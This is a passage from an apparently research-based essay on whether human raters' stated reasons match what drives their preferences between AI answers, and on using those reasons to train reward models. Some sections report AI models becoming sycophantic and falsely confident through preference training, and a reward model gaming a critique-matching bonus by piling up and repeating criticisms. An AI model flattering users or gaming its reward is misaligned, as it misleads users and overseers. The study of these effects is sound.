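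What raters are thinking about can also affect how they read a text. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted some annotators to draw on their own experience before judging texts. The prompt changed what these annotators treated as evidence in their written reasons, such as whether they relied on a personal episode or the literal wording. Their readings diverged more, but they were no more tentative. Everyone in the experiment wrote reasons, so it shows the effect of the prompt, not of writing reasons.

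Seeing someone else's reason can also change a rater's choice. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models swayed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. A rater who asks a chatbot to draft the explanation before choosing might therefore submit a different label, as well as a reason that isn't their own.

Tiredness or distress might change judgments in the same way. Someone who has spent a shift reading disturbing material may start to prefer warmer answers, and if many raters work under the same conditions, averaging their choices will not remove the effect. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require showing the same pairs to the same people at different points in their working day.

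### When the explained choice may be better

Wilson's argument depends on people's first reactions usually serving them well. This is less certain with text, because people may first react to length or bullet points. A rater who has to explain a preference for the neighbours' note with bullets may reread both notes and notice that one has no phone number. In that case, giving a reason improves the choice, as the excerpts did in the relevance experiments.

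Pausing to explain a choice may help raters follow a rule such as putting accuracy before friendliness. Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and E. J. Masicampo argue, in a commentary on Newell and Shanks, that conscious thought helps people apply abstract principles and compare the consequences of different options. Wilson and colleagues also concede that examining one's reasons can be useful when the first reaction is one a person would rather not have, such as racial prejudice.

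Whether choices made with or without giving reasons are the better training target probably depends on how people will use the text. If a note to neighbours needs to include a phone number, a rater who checks for one judges the note better than a rater who likes its layout. Readers of a story or a letter of condolence don't have to justify their response, so a quick, unexplained preference is closer to the reaction the writer wants. But the evidence for this distinction comes from web pages, jams and posters, and an experiment on prose would be needed to confirm it.

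A developer might avoid the problem by asking raters how each text made them feel, without asking why. Wilson and colleagues report that focusing on feelings does not disrupt people's attitudes the way analysing reasons does. A developer could also collect labels from one group and reasons from another. That would protect the first group's labels, but the reasons would not come from the people who chose the labels.

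## Do raters' reasons match the features that predict their choices?

If raters can report what drove their choices, their reasons should match the features that predict those choices better than an outsider's guesses would. Reasons that raters make up or take from the guidelines should match no better than those guesses. PRISM can be used to check this because its participants scored several answers to the same prompt and also indicated, in three different ways, what they cared about.

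### What PRISM participants reported

Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to show how much it mattered to them that an AI system had certain qualities, such as being factual and informative, safe, creative or fluent. They then held up to seven conversations and scored the models' answers to the opening prompt of each. After each conversation, they went back to the opening answer they had scored highest and used sliders to rate it on seven qualities, and then to rate how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. They also wrote feedback on the conversation in their own words, with a median length of 25 words.

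The "reasons" in PRISM are slider ratings of qualities that the researchers had named. Participants could give every quality full marks, but they could not add their own. The paid participants also wrote open feedback, which looks more like a rationale, but it covered the whole conversation instead of the choice between the first answers. So PRISM can test written reasons only indirectly.

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers scored by 1,396 participants. They compared each answer only with others that the same person scored for the same prompt, which kept generous scorers and easy prompts from distorting the results. They also controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

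Seven of the twelve text features were proxies for qualities in the survey. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words per 100 words stood in for "factual and informative", and the count of cautionary phrases stood in for safety. The survey had not asked about the other five features: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or agreement, and language in which a model refused or pointed out that it was only an AI.

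### The weight on length

The strongest predictor was a feature that was not in the survey. The table shows how many points higher or lower participants scored an answer when a feature was one standard deviation above its average for that prompt, with the other features held equal.

| Text feature | Difference in rating (points) | Did the survey ask about a matching quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | No |
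| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | Yes, helpfulness |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | No |
| Coherence | 1.58 | Yes, fluency |
| Cautionary phrases | 0.05 | Yes, safety |

These weights leave much unexplained. A typical participant's highest and lowest scores for the same prompt were 52 points apart. Which model wrote each answer and where it appeared accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variation in scores within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6 per cent. A reason that matches none of the features may therefore still refer to a real quality of the answer, such as its correctness, which none of the features measured.

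The weight on length also varied. It was higher when participants had written a long prompt or chosen a controversial topic. It fell to 1.84 points in later turns, when they compared two answers from the same model.

These results all come from short answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same participants, explains that the original researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words. Not every model stayed under the limit, and the median answer was 57 words. Among answers that short, a longer one may have contained more of what the person wanted to know, so the results don't show that people would prefer a 900-word answer to a 600-word one.

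### Slider reasons follow impressions of the answer

Chen and colleagues planned in advance to test whether participants' reasons followed the measured features or their own impressions of the answer. They first tried to predict each slider reason from the features alone, using the difference between the chosen answer and the others. They then added the participant's rating of how well the chosen answer did on the quality in question. A value of 1 in the table would mean the slider reason rose by one standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in the predictor.

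| Predictor of the slider reason | Text features only | With the participant's impression added |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature standing in for the quality | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Length | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Lists and headings | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Impression of the answer on that quality | not included | 0.547 |

Participants who said they chose an answer because it was informative usually also rated it as informative, but it was barely longer or denser in facts than the other answers. Participants' ratings of an answer's creativity predicted how much weight they gave creativity as a reason, but hardly predicted the other reasons. They were therefore distinguishing between reasons, not just moving every slider to the right for answers they liked.

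The mismatch could be because participants reported impressions, which the researchers' features captured poorly. Numbers and capitalised words had almost no connection with how factual and informative an answer seemed (0.01), while longer answers seemed more informative (0.09). For five of the seven qualities, the feature most closely linked to participants' impressions was one the survey had left out.

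The results were similar for participants' general priorities. Those who put a high priority on factual answers gave no extra credit, on average, to answers that scored well on the matching text feature, but they did give higher scores to models that other participants had found factual. Averaged over the seven qualities, the extra credit was zero when the researchers used text features and 0.85 rating points when they used other participants' judgments. The effect disappeared when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. People's stated priorities therefore matched their ratings to some extent, but the researchers could detect this only by using other participants' judgments to measure each quality.

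The figure of 0.547 is weaker evidence for the accuracy of reasons than it looks. Participants rated how informative an answer was and, in the same questionnaire, how much informativeness mattered to their choice, so they may just have kept the two ratings consistent. They also gave these ratings only for the answer they had chosen, so PRISM can't show whether they would have found a rejected answer just as informative. If they would have, informativeness can't have decided the choice. Chen and colleagues accept that the close match could come from shared wording or from participants reconstructing their reasons after the choice.

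Participants also gave similar reasons in different conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves, the ratings of each reason correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between the halves. People may have steady tastes, but they may also have stock explanations, or some may habitually use the top of the scale.

### How a true reason can mislead

An invented example shows what can go wrong even when raters report their impressions perfectly. Suppose that their impression of how informative an answer is depends on two things:

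perceived informativeness = 0.8 × length + 0.2 × facts

Length and number of facts are each scaled so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers. Raters choose whichever answer seems more informative, with some random variation that follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

Now suppose that one answer is one unit longer than another but has one unit fewer facts. The gap in perceived informativeness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65, so about 65 raters in 100 choose the longer answer and explain that it was more informative. They are truthfully reporting the impression that decided their choice.

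A developer who fits weights to thousands of these choices will recover 0.8 for length and 0.2 for facts, as long as the two vary independently in the data. A reward model will learn the same pattern implicitly, so training on the choices will reward an extra unit of length four times as much as an extra unit of facts. If padding is also easier to produce than facts, training will favor padding even more.

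The developer could instead trust the raters' written reasons and train the model to include more facts. An answer with one more unit of facts and the same length would win only 55 comparisons in 100, whereas an answer one unit longer with the same facts would win 69. The answer with more facts would be better for someone who needed them, but a developer who judged the training by raters' choices might conclude that it had failed.

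In real data, longer answers often contain more facts, which makes the problem harder to spot. The PRISM measure of informativeness is a density, so any preference raters have for the extra facts in a longer answer counts towards the weight on length. A developer who removed the effect of length from the ratings could therefore also remove a reward for information.

Developers can also build a reward model from perceived qualities instead of text features. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score answers on 13 qualities, such as readability, factuality and having enough detail, and then fitted weights for these scores to predict human choices. They used the resulting model to pick the best of 16 answers. On Anthropic's data, another language model preferred their best version's picks to randomly selected answers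 81 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a standard reward model's picks.

This makes a reward model easier to inspect, but it doesn't solve the problem in the invented example. A language model's judgment of "enough detail" may depend on length just as a rater's does, and giving weight to that judgment would then reward padding as if it were detail. No people judged the answers in that comparison either.

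### What open feedback added

Participants' written feedback revealed more about length than the sliders did. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find feedback that asked for shorter or longer answers. They detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7 per cent of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24 per cent. They then checked whether people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when scoring.

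| Feedback used | Change in the weight on length (rating points) |
|---|---|
| From the participant's other conversations | −0.78 |
| From earlier conversations only | −0.68 |
| From the same conversation | −0.10 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The changes are for a one-standard-deviation increase in how often participants asked for shorter rather than longer answers. The result for earlier conversations is the most useful because the feedback came before the scores it predicted, so participants can't have written it to justify those scores.

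The effect is large for people who complain often and modest for everyone else. The researchers estimate that someone who asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations would give length about 1.2 points less weight. If this person started from the average weight of 5.56, they would still give longer answers higher scores.

The lack of a clear result for the same conversation matters more for written rationales, because a rationale concerns one choice. Someone who writes "too long" after a conversation may have given their top score to the longest of the first four answers and grown tired of long ones later. One short comment is also a noisier measure than several, especially when the rules miss most requests. PRISM therefore offers some evidence that people's comments over several conversations reveal a lasting taste, but no evidence that a single comment identifies the reason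 for the choice it follows.

An independent coder also identified about three-quarters of the requests that the rules detected. The rules detected only about a fifth of the requests that the coder identified, and often missed indirect ones, such as asking for more examples. The researchers don't know whether this makes the link with length look stronger or weaker than it is.

The coder also checked only a minority of the requests for shorter answers. About 98 participants (7 per cent) asked for shorter answers, but the feedback set aside for checking contained only 22 such requests, so most must have come from the feedback the researchers had used to develop the rules. The finding may still be right, but other researchers should test it on new data. Chen and colleagues label the analysis exploratory.

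The final test was whether participants' feedback and slider reasons helped to predict their choices. A model that used the text features and no personal information correctly predicted which of two answers a participant preferred 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding the person's feedback from other conversations improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in every 770. Adding their slider reasons from other conversations lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. A better statistical model with no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

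Feedback was the only kind of personal information that detectably improved the predictions, and only barely, with a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.24 points. Demographic details and experience with AI made the predictions 0.55 points worse. The researchers made twelve comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so chance alone could easily have produced one narrow improvement. But the rules for reading the feedback missed most of the requests in it, so a better reading of the same feedback might have helped more.

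A person's feedback could be accurate and still add little, because the average participant gave the model few examples of their taste. Participants differed in how much they rewarded length. If their weights followed a bell curve with the average and spread that Chen and colleagues estimated, about one in eleven would have preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few for the researchers to tell reliably who those people were. When the researchers estimated a person's weights separately from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated, which simulations showed was to be expected with so little data.

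The same difficulty would arise with Nvidia's raters. Going by the size of HelpSteer3, the average rater judged perhaps 20 or 30 pairs, which is too few to check one rater's reasons against that rater's own weights. Some raters will have judged far more.

### Confident answers and agreeable ones

In PRISM, length goes with a sense of being well informed, but the data can't establish that one causes the other. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides stronger evidence that style changes perceived quality. In its experiment, people marked errors in answers generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. They preferred the more assertive answers and tended to judge them as more factual than they were.

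A rater might truthfully write "more accurate" about an answer that only sounded more certain. Training on those choices would teach a model to sound certain, and Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in a model trained on human preferences. They also found that people gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies when scoring answers overall. Raters may therefore mention accuracy in their reasons more than it influences their choices.

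Written reasons may miss a preference for answers that agree with the user, because few raters would admit to being flattered. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a weight for each feature to predict the raters' choices.

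The 23 features predicted held-out choices with 71.3 per cent accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to win. But the features are GPT-4's judgments about the answers, so they are closer to a rater's impressions than a word count would be. GPT-4 may also label an answer truthful for the wrong reasons.

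No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. If agreeing with the user raises that chance from 50 to 56 per cent, it changes about six in every hundred choices between answers that differ in this way. Even raters who knew exactly why they chose would then rarely give it as their main reason. So the rarity of sycophantic factors in the HelpSteer2 reasons is not, by itself, good evidence that raters were hiding or missing an influence on their choices. Sharma and colleagues had no written reasons to compare with their weights, so the two results can't be matched pair by pair.

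Later work suggests that raters who seem to reward flattery are partly rewarding correctness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more approving on average, but the two answers were often equally approving, and the gap varied between datasets. The largest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A rater who explains such a choice by writing "it's correct" may be giving the real reason, and a researcher who counts the answer as sycophantic would then wrongly see a mismatch between the reason and the choice.

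A model trained on raters' choices learns whatever features drive those choices. Kirk and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama on the choices in PRISM. Two years after the original study, they invited 530 of the participants back to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the models trained on PRISM to the one that was not, but the trained models were also wordier, more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. The priorities survey had no question about whether participants wanted longer answers or a closer relationship with a chatbot.

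Kirk and colleagues also tried giving a model a description of each person. Some descriptions contained only demographic details such as age and employment, while others also summarized the person's stated preferences and past choices. Participants liked this model less than the ones trained on choices, and the richer summary made little difference. This is weak evidence against stated preferences, because the summaries mixed statements with choices and a short description in the prompt is a much weaker intervention than training.

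### Stated tastes in fiction and poetry

Readers' choices between pieces of creative writing should be harder to explain than their choices between answers to questions. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 readers from the freelance site Upwork $100 each to fill in a survey about their reading and then choose between 100 pairs of short texts. These were excerpts of about 150 words from novels, stories and poems, some of them by language models. In the survey, readers rated the importance of qualities such as "original style" and "skillful and rich language" on a four-point scale.

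The survey came before the choices and covered reading in general, so it contains no reasons for particular choices. Chung and colleagues kept the choices simple because they thought non-experts might find it difficult to say what they liked about a text.

Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than chance (0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models that used both a reader's survey answers and choices from many readers did not reliably beat a model trained only on that reader's own choices, which reached 75.8 per cent accuracy. Chung and colleagues concluded that people's stated preferences had limited value for predicting their choices.

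That comparison is weaker evidence against stated preferences than it seems, because the 75.8 per cent is probably too high. The researchers tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best result. Each test contained only ten pairs, so random guessing in every round would give a best score of about 74 per cent on average. The real inflation is smaller because successive rounds of training give similar predictions, but we can't tell from the published figure how much of the 75.8 per cent reflects an ability to predict choices. The same procedure would add far less to the 67.7 per cent reported for predicting the majority's choice, because those tests contained 200 pairs.

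The survey may also have failed for the same reason as PRISM's text features. "Original style" is a perceived quality, and a program given only an excerpt's text has to infer whether a reader will find it original. Even if readers knew their own taste perfectly, their survey answers could still be of no use to the program.

### Explanations in annotators' own words

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison between free-text explanations and the features of the texts in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. In each of seven datasets, they used a program to find how paired answers tended to differ, without choosing the features in advance, and a language model to describe each difference in plain words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

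The features that predicted raters' choices differed between datasets. Reddit users favoured informal language, while annotators in PRISM and Anthropic's dataset disliked it. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points at equal length. A rater's reason that mentions formatting might therefore match the features that predict choices in one dataset but not in another.

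One of the datasets, Community Alignment, includes explanations that annotators wrote for some of their choices. The program had no access to these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether the explanation matched any of the roughly four features the program had found to differ between the two answers.

| Study | Evidence about choices | What people reported |
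|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Scores for answers to the same prompt | Slider reasons and open feedback on the conversation, from paid participants |
| Hosking and colleagues | Overall scores for answers that varied in tone | Judgments of errors |
| Sharma and colleagues | Choices between pairs | Nothing beyond the choice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Scores and rankings of four models | General descriptions of what they wanted from AI |
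| Chung and colleagues | Choices between short literary texts | A survey of reading tastes, from paid readers |
| Movva and colleagues | Choices in seven datasets | Written explanations of individual choices, in one dataset |

The explanations matched at least one feature in 60.4 per cent of cases. When Movva and colleagues substituted four random features on which the answers did not differ, 33.3 per cent still matched, so a fair number of matches come from vague explanations or broad features. The correction for guessing that Dulany and O'Connell applied to the card-sorting experiment would put the share of explanations that match for reasons other than chance at about 41 per cent. Movva and colleagues were surprised that so many explanations matched, given how brief many of them are and how badly people describe their own reasoning.

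This is good evidence that many raters wrote about real differences between the answers they had read, but weaker evidence of why they chose as they did. A reason counted as a match if it named any feature on which the answers differed, whether or not that feature affected choices. Suppose the program found that only one of two notes to the neighbours had bullet points and a cheerful greeting. The reason "it's friendlier" would count as a match even if the bullet points had decided the rater's choice.

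An explanation may also be true even if it doesn't match the features. The program describes each pair with only about four features, and these recover about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model learns about people's choices. An annotator might have chosen an answer for a single good suggestion that no general feature would capture. As Movva and colleagues point out, the features only predict choices, so even an explanation that named the strongest predictor could be wrong about the cause.

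## Does training on written reasons improve the reward model?

Many Community Alignment annotators wrote about real differences between the answers, but nobody could tell whether those differences determined their choices. A developer may not need to know, because if the reasons contain information that the labels lack, a reward model trained on both should predict new choices better than one trained on labels alone.

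In the example of the note to the neighbours, a reason that correctly names the difference that mattered to the rater immediately narrows down which features could explain the preference. Thousands of labels would also do this if the features vary independently, so reasons should help most when a developer has few labels.

### Nvidia's Pairwise Justifier

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on written reasons improves a reward model. They used HelpSteer2-Preference, which they believed was the first public dataset of general-purpose preferences to include reasons written by people. Scale AI's raters wrote 24,698 reasons of about 100 words each, usually two or three per pair of responses.

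The researchers built what they called a Pairwise Justifier from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model a prompt and two responses, asked which was better, and trained it to reproduce the rater's explanation followed by a verdict such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2". To judge a new pair, the model writes an explanation and a verdict, and a program extracts the verdict. They also added a copy of each pair with the responses swapped, so that the model would not learn the raters' slight preference for the second response.

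They then trained versions with parts removed. One learned from a single reason per pair, another learned only the sentence that stated the verdict, which contained "because" nearly half the time, and a third learned to give just the number of the better response. For comparison, they trained conventional reward models, which score each response separately.

The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one response counts as the right choice. The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories, including Chat-Hard, which tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a good one, and Reasoning, which covers maths and code.

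| What the model learned from | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Llama before training) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| One full reason per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| Up to three full reasons per pair | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Label only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Scores fitted to choices alone (best version) | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
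| Scores fitted to choices and helpfulness ratings | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

Training on the reasons worked better than no training, but training on the label alone worked better than either, by 1.9 points over the reasons. The best conventional model scored six points higher than the Pairwise Justifier, partly because it used the raters' separate helpfulness ratings, which the Pairwise Justifier did not. The fairer comparison is with the model that learned from choices alone, which scored 92.7.

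### Were the reasons uninformative?

Wang and colleagues suspected that comparing two responses in writing is harder for a model than scoring one, because it must in effect score both and then work out which score is higher. They didn't conclude that raters' reasons contain nothing useful. Strong general models that judged the same way, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o at 86.7, also scored below the conventional reward models.

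This explains why every model that wrote a verdict did worse than the score-based ones. It can't explain why removing the reasons helped, since the label-only version judged pairs in the same way. The researchers suggested this happened because the model can work out why one response is better more effectively by itself than by relying on people's explanations.

Raters' written reasons could all be true and still not improve the reward model. Suppose raters regularly mark down notes without a phone number. A large model that sees both texts and thousands of labels may discover this unaided, in which case telling it adds nothing. Finding no improvement would then show that the reasons were redundant, which is compatible with raters knowing exactly why they chose.

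The training method probably also made the reasons less useful. When a model learns to reproduce a 100-word explanation and a short verdict, most of the training goes toward the explanation, including the rater's phrasing, spelling and order of points, which don't help it pick the better response. And because the verdict comes last, one bad sentence in the explanation can lead to the wrong verdict.

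The version trained on full reasons scored lower overall than the label-only version, but it did better in Chat-Hard, by 82.2 to 80.0. Wang and colleagues considered that category closest to what their raters had been doing. Most of the overall deficit came from Reasoning, where the full-reasons version trailed by six points. Without that category, the gap would have been about 0.6 points. The raters had judged answers to general questions, so their reasons may have taught the model to discuss structure and detail where only a correct answer mattered. But with under 3,000 pairs spread over four categories, a two-point lead in one of them may reflect only a dozen or so judgments.

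The benefit of using three reasons instead of one is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues thought that several reasons showed the model more varied ways to reach a verdict. But the larger set also had 23,487 training examples, compared with 6,287 in the smaller one, and extra examples tend to help whatever they contain.

RewardBench was a flawed test, and Wang and colleagues had stopped using it by the time they reported on HelpSteer3 in 2025. The best models were scoring above 95 per cent, and some right answers could be identified by their layout. In the maths problems, the preferred responses put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after a heading. The category in which training on reasons did worst is therefore also a poor test of whether reasons help.

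Wang and colleagues warned in 2024 that their results came from about 6,600 general tasks with free-form reasons, and that more data or more structured reasons might change the conclusion. Their experiment is good evidence against training a model to imitate reasons, which is only one way to use them.

### Models that write their own reasons

Writing before judging did not itself stop reward models from improving. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained generative reward models, which write a critique and then give a score. The model wrote several critiques of the same responses, and training reinforced those whose judgment agreed with the raters' label, regardless of the reasons they gave.

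These generative models beat the conventional ones on two harder tests. On RM-Bench, where a wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word, the best generative model scored 84.2 per cent and the best conventional one 82.4. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise correct answers, the scores were 75.1 and 73.7. When trained on the older HelpSteer2 choices, the generative model scored 81.7 on RM-Bench and the conventional one 77.3.

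The conventional and generative reward models were built on different base models, which may explain part of the gap between them. The conventional ones started from a version of Llama. The researchers tried to make a generative model from it, but that failed, so they had to switch to a model that already reasoned at length before answering. Using a generative model in training also takes far more computing, because each judgment needs more than a hundred times as much as a conventional model's.

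The advantage may be greater for creative work. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced 1,800 human-checked pairs of texts in eight creative genres, with both texts in each pair free of errors and similar in length. Without those differences to rely on, conventional reward models picked the preferred text 52.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Generative ones did much better, although the accuracy of both kinds varied widely by genre.

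These results show that a reward model can benefit from putting reasons into words, but they aren't evidence about raters' reasons, because the models wrote the critiques themselves. The obvious next step was to use people's reasons to check whether a model's reasons were good.

### Rewarding agreement with people's critiques

A model choosing between two responses will often pick the right one for a bad reason, and training on labels will then reinforce that reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often this happened by comparing models' critiques with critiques that people had written for HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique missed the raters' main points 26 per cent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34 per cent.

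The researchers counted these critiques as flawed, which assumes that raters named the points that mattered. Raters leave a great deal out, so some of these critiques may have identified a real difference that the rater never mentioned. The researchers checked their measure against 49 examples they had labelled by hand, and the cheaper version they used for training agreed with 86 per cent of the labels, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

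They then changed the training reward to 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 point for a right one, plus a bonus if the verdict was right and the main arguments of the model's critique resembled those of the human critique. The model no longer had to copy anyone's wording, and it could leave out the trivial points in a reason. Since most of their 164,000 training pairs had no human critique, they also trained a second model to predict the bonus for those pairs.

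Their cleanest comparison kept everything else the same and removed only the bonus:

| Test | Labels only | Labels and bonus for matching human critiques |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4 | 57.6 |
| SCAN (mixed tasks) | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| HREF (following instructions) | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| LitBench (creative writing) | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| WQ-Arena (general writing) | 53.1 | 54.2 |
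| WritingPreferenceBench | 53.3 | 55.2 |

The bonus improved scores on all seven tests. The published averages suggest a gain of 3.2 points, but the one for the version with the bonus is too high to be the average of its seven scores. Recalculating from the table gives a gain of 1.9 points, with an average of 2.4 on the four general tests and 1.1 on the three writing tests. People's critiques therefore added some information, but less when the task was to judge prose.

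A written reason can improve the reward model even if it isn't why the rater chose that response, as long as the quality it names usually belongs to the preferred response. Suppose a rater chose B for its bullet points but wrote that A had a factual error, which it did. Rewarding the model for noticing the error will help it on other pairs where the better response is the accurate one.

The model trained with the bonus also used "unusable" and "incorrect" more often in its critiques than the label-only version, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging" less often. The researchers took this as a sign that its critiques had become more precise. The same change would be expected if the model were learning Nvidia's guidelines, which told raters to put instructions and correctness ahead of formatting and clarity. Both explanations may be true, but a developer who wants engaging prose should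 be wary of a method that makes the reward model comment less on whether a text is engaging.

Models also learned to exploit the bonus. When the bonus depended on how many of the human points a critique covered, the model wrote too many criticisms, which made it more likely to cover those points. With a better measure and longer training, it began to repeat the same criticism, and the researchers had to add a check for repetition to the instructions for the model that compared the critiques.

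### Extracting criteria from people's critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made fuller use of people's critiques. They took 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with labels only. For each of the 12,000, a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critique into a rubric, a short list of the points that a good critique of that pair should cover. They trained a small model to produce such rubrics for new pairs and another to check a critique against a rubric. The checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the critique's score is

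2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Suppose that the rubric for the neighbours' note has four points: B gives the hours clearly, B has no phone number, B has a spelling mistake, and A is curt. A critique that gets two of them right, omits one and misstates one scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. As in the Alibaba experiment, only critiques that reach the right verdict earn anything for this score.

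The researchers also used the rubrics when training would otherwise have stalled. If every critique the model wrote for a pair led to the wrong verdict, they showed it one of those critiques with the points it had missed or got wrong, and let it try again without telling it which response had won.

They compared this with several other ways of using the same human critiques, starting from two different models, and averaged the scores over seven tests.

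| Use of people's critiques | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Model imitates the critiques (12,000 pairs) | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| None, labels only (60,000 pairs) | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Bonus for consistency with the critiques (12,000 pairs) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonus for similarity, extended to pairs without critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
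| Rubrics extracted from the critiques | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation did worst, as it had for Nvidia, and left the smaller model worse than it was before training. The comparison is not quite fair, because the imitation-trained version saw only a fifth of the pairs. Alibaba's method of rewarding similarity to the critiques did no better than using labels alone. This casts some doubt on the earlier gain of 1.9 points, although the Alibaba researchers had three times as many critiques.

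The version with a bonus for consistency did almost as well with 12,000 pairs as the label-only version did with 60,000. A critique may improve the model as much as several extra labels, which would be strong evidence that critiques contain information. Or the labels on the other 48,000 pairs, which came from a mixture of older datasets, may have added very little. A label-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs would have shown which explanation is right, but the results don't include one.

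Rubrics gave the clearest improvement, about three points over labels alone. They also raised the average of the two writing tests, from 59.7 to 63.4 for the smaller model and from 64.3 to 67.4 for the larger. Li and colleagues then used the larger reward model to train a writing model. GPT-5.5 gave its creative writing a score of 21.4, compared with 19.2 when the reward model had learned from labels alone, but no person judged the writing.

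It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from people's critiques. Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and raised the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 in steps, and the results improved at every step. But each extra critique reached the reward model through Qwen3.7-Max, a far more capable model, which chose what to keep and how to word it, and may well have added its own points. The study lacks a control in which Qwen3.7-Max writes rubrics for the same pairs from the texts and labels alone. If those rubrics worked as well, a strong model could have supplied everything the raters' critiques contributed.

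The critiques in these experiments may be either HelpSteer3's short reasons for each choice or its longer assessments of single responses, which don't explain why a rater chose one response over another.

### Feedback that doesn't explain a choice

Each kind of human feedback requires something different from the person who gives it, though people sometimes cite researchers' success with several other kinds as evidence that written reasons are useful.

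Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues asked people to comment on a summary written by a model. The model used the comment to rewrite the summary in several ways, and the researchers trained it on the rewrite that best incorporated the comment. Such a comment is advice on how to improve one text. "Add a phone number" can be good advice even if the person giving it would not have chosen the text with the phone number, and a developer can test it by checking whether the rewritten text is better. In contrast, "B is better because it gives more information" is a rater's explanation of a past choice, which no rewrite can confirm.

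In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and co-workers asked people to mark the passages in long answers that were irrelevant, repetitive or false, and to note what was missing. They trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. These marks are easier to check than a written reason because a second person can look at the same passage and agree or disagree. But the researchers chose the types of fault, so the marks can't reveal a quality the researchers hadn't thought of. The marks also don't show how much any fault would have influenced a rater's choice between answers.

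Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu trained a reward model to prefer professional writers' revisions of AI-generated paragraphs to the originals. An editor can remove a cliché or shorten a sentence without saying what was wrong with it, so edits can capture qualities such as rhythm that most raters can't describe. But when an editor makes ten changes, the edits don't show which ones mattered. These editors were also professionals, so their success is weak evidence of what crowd raters can report.

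HelpSteer3's assessments of single responses come closest to reasons. *RLBFF* (2025) describes using a model to turn these human-written assessments into principles with yes-or-no answers, each with a supporting passage. For the neighbours' note, one principle might be "Gives a contact number", with "no" for text B. *RLBFF* reports that reward models trained on this data performed very well on three tests, including one its researchers built to measure how well a model applies a given principle. Such a model can judge whether a response satisfies a principle, but the developer still has to decide which principles to train for.

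### Reasons and rubrics that models wrote

Much of the recent enthusiasm for adding reasons to preference data is about reasons that raters didn't write. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) used a language model to explain the labels in existing datasets and added the explanations to the training data. The trained models needed fewer preference pairs to reach the same quality, were less wordy, and made up fewer facts.

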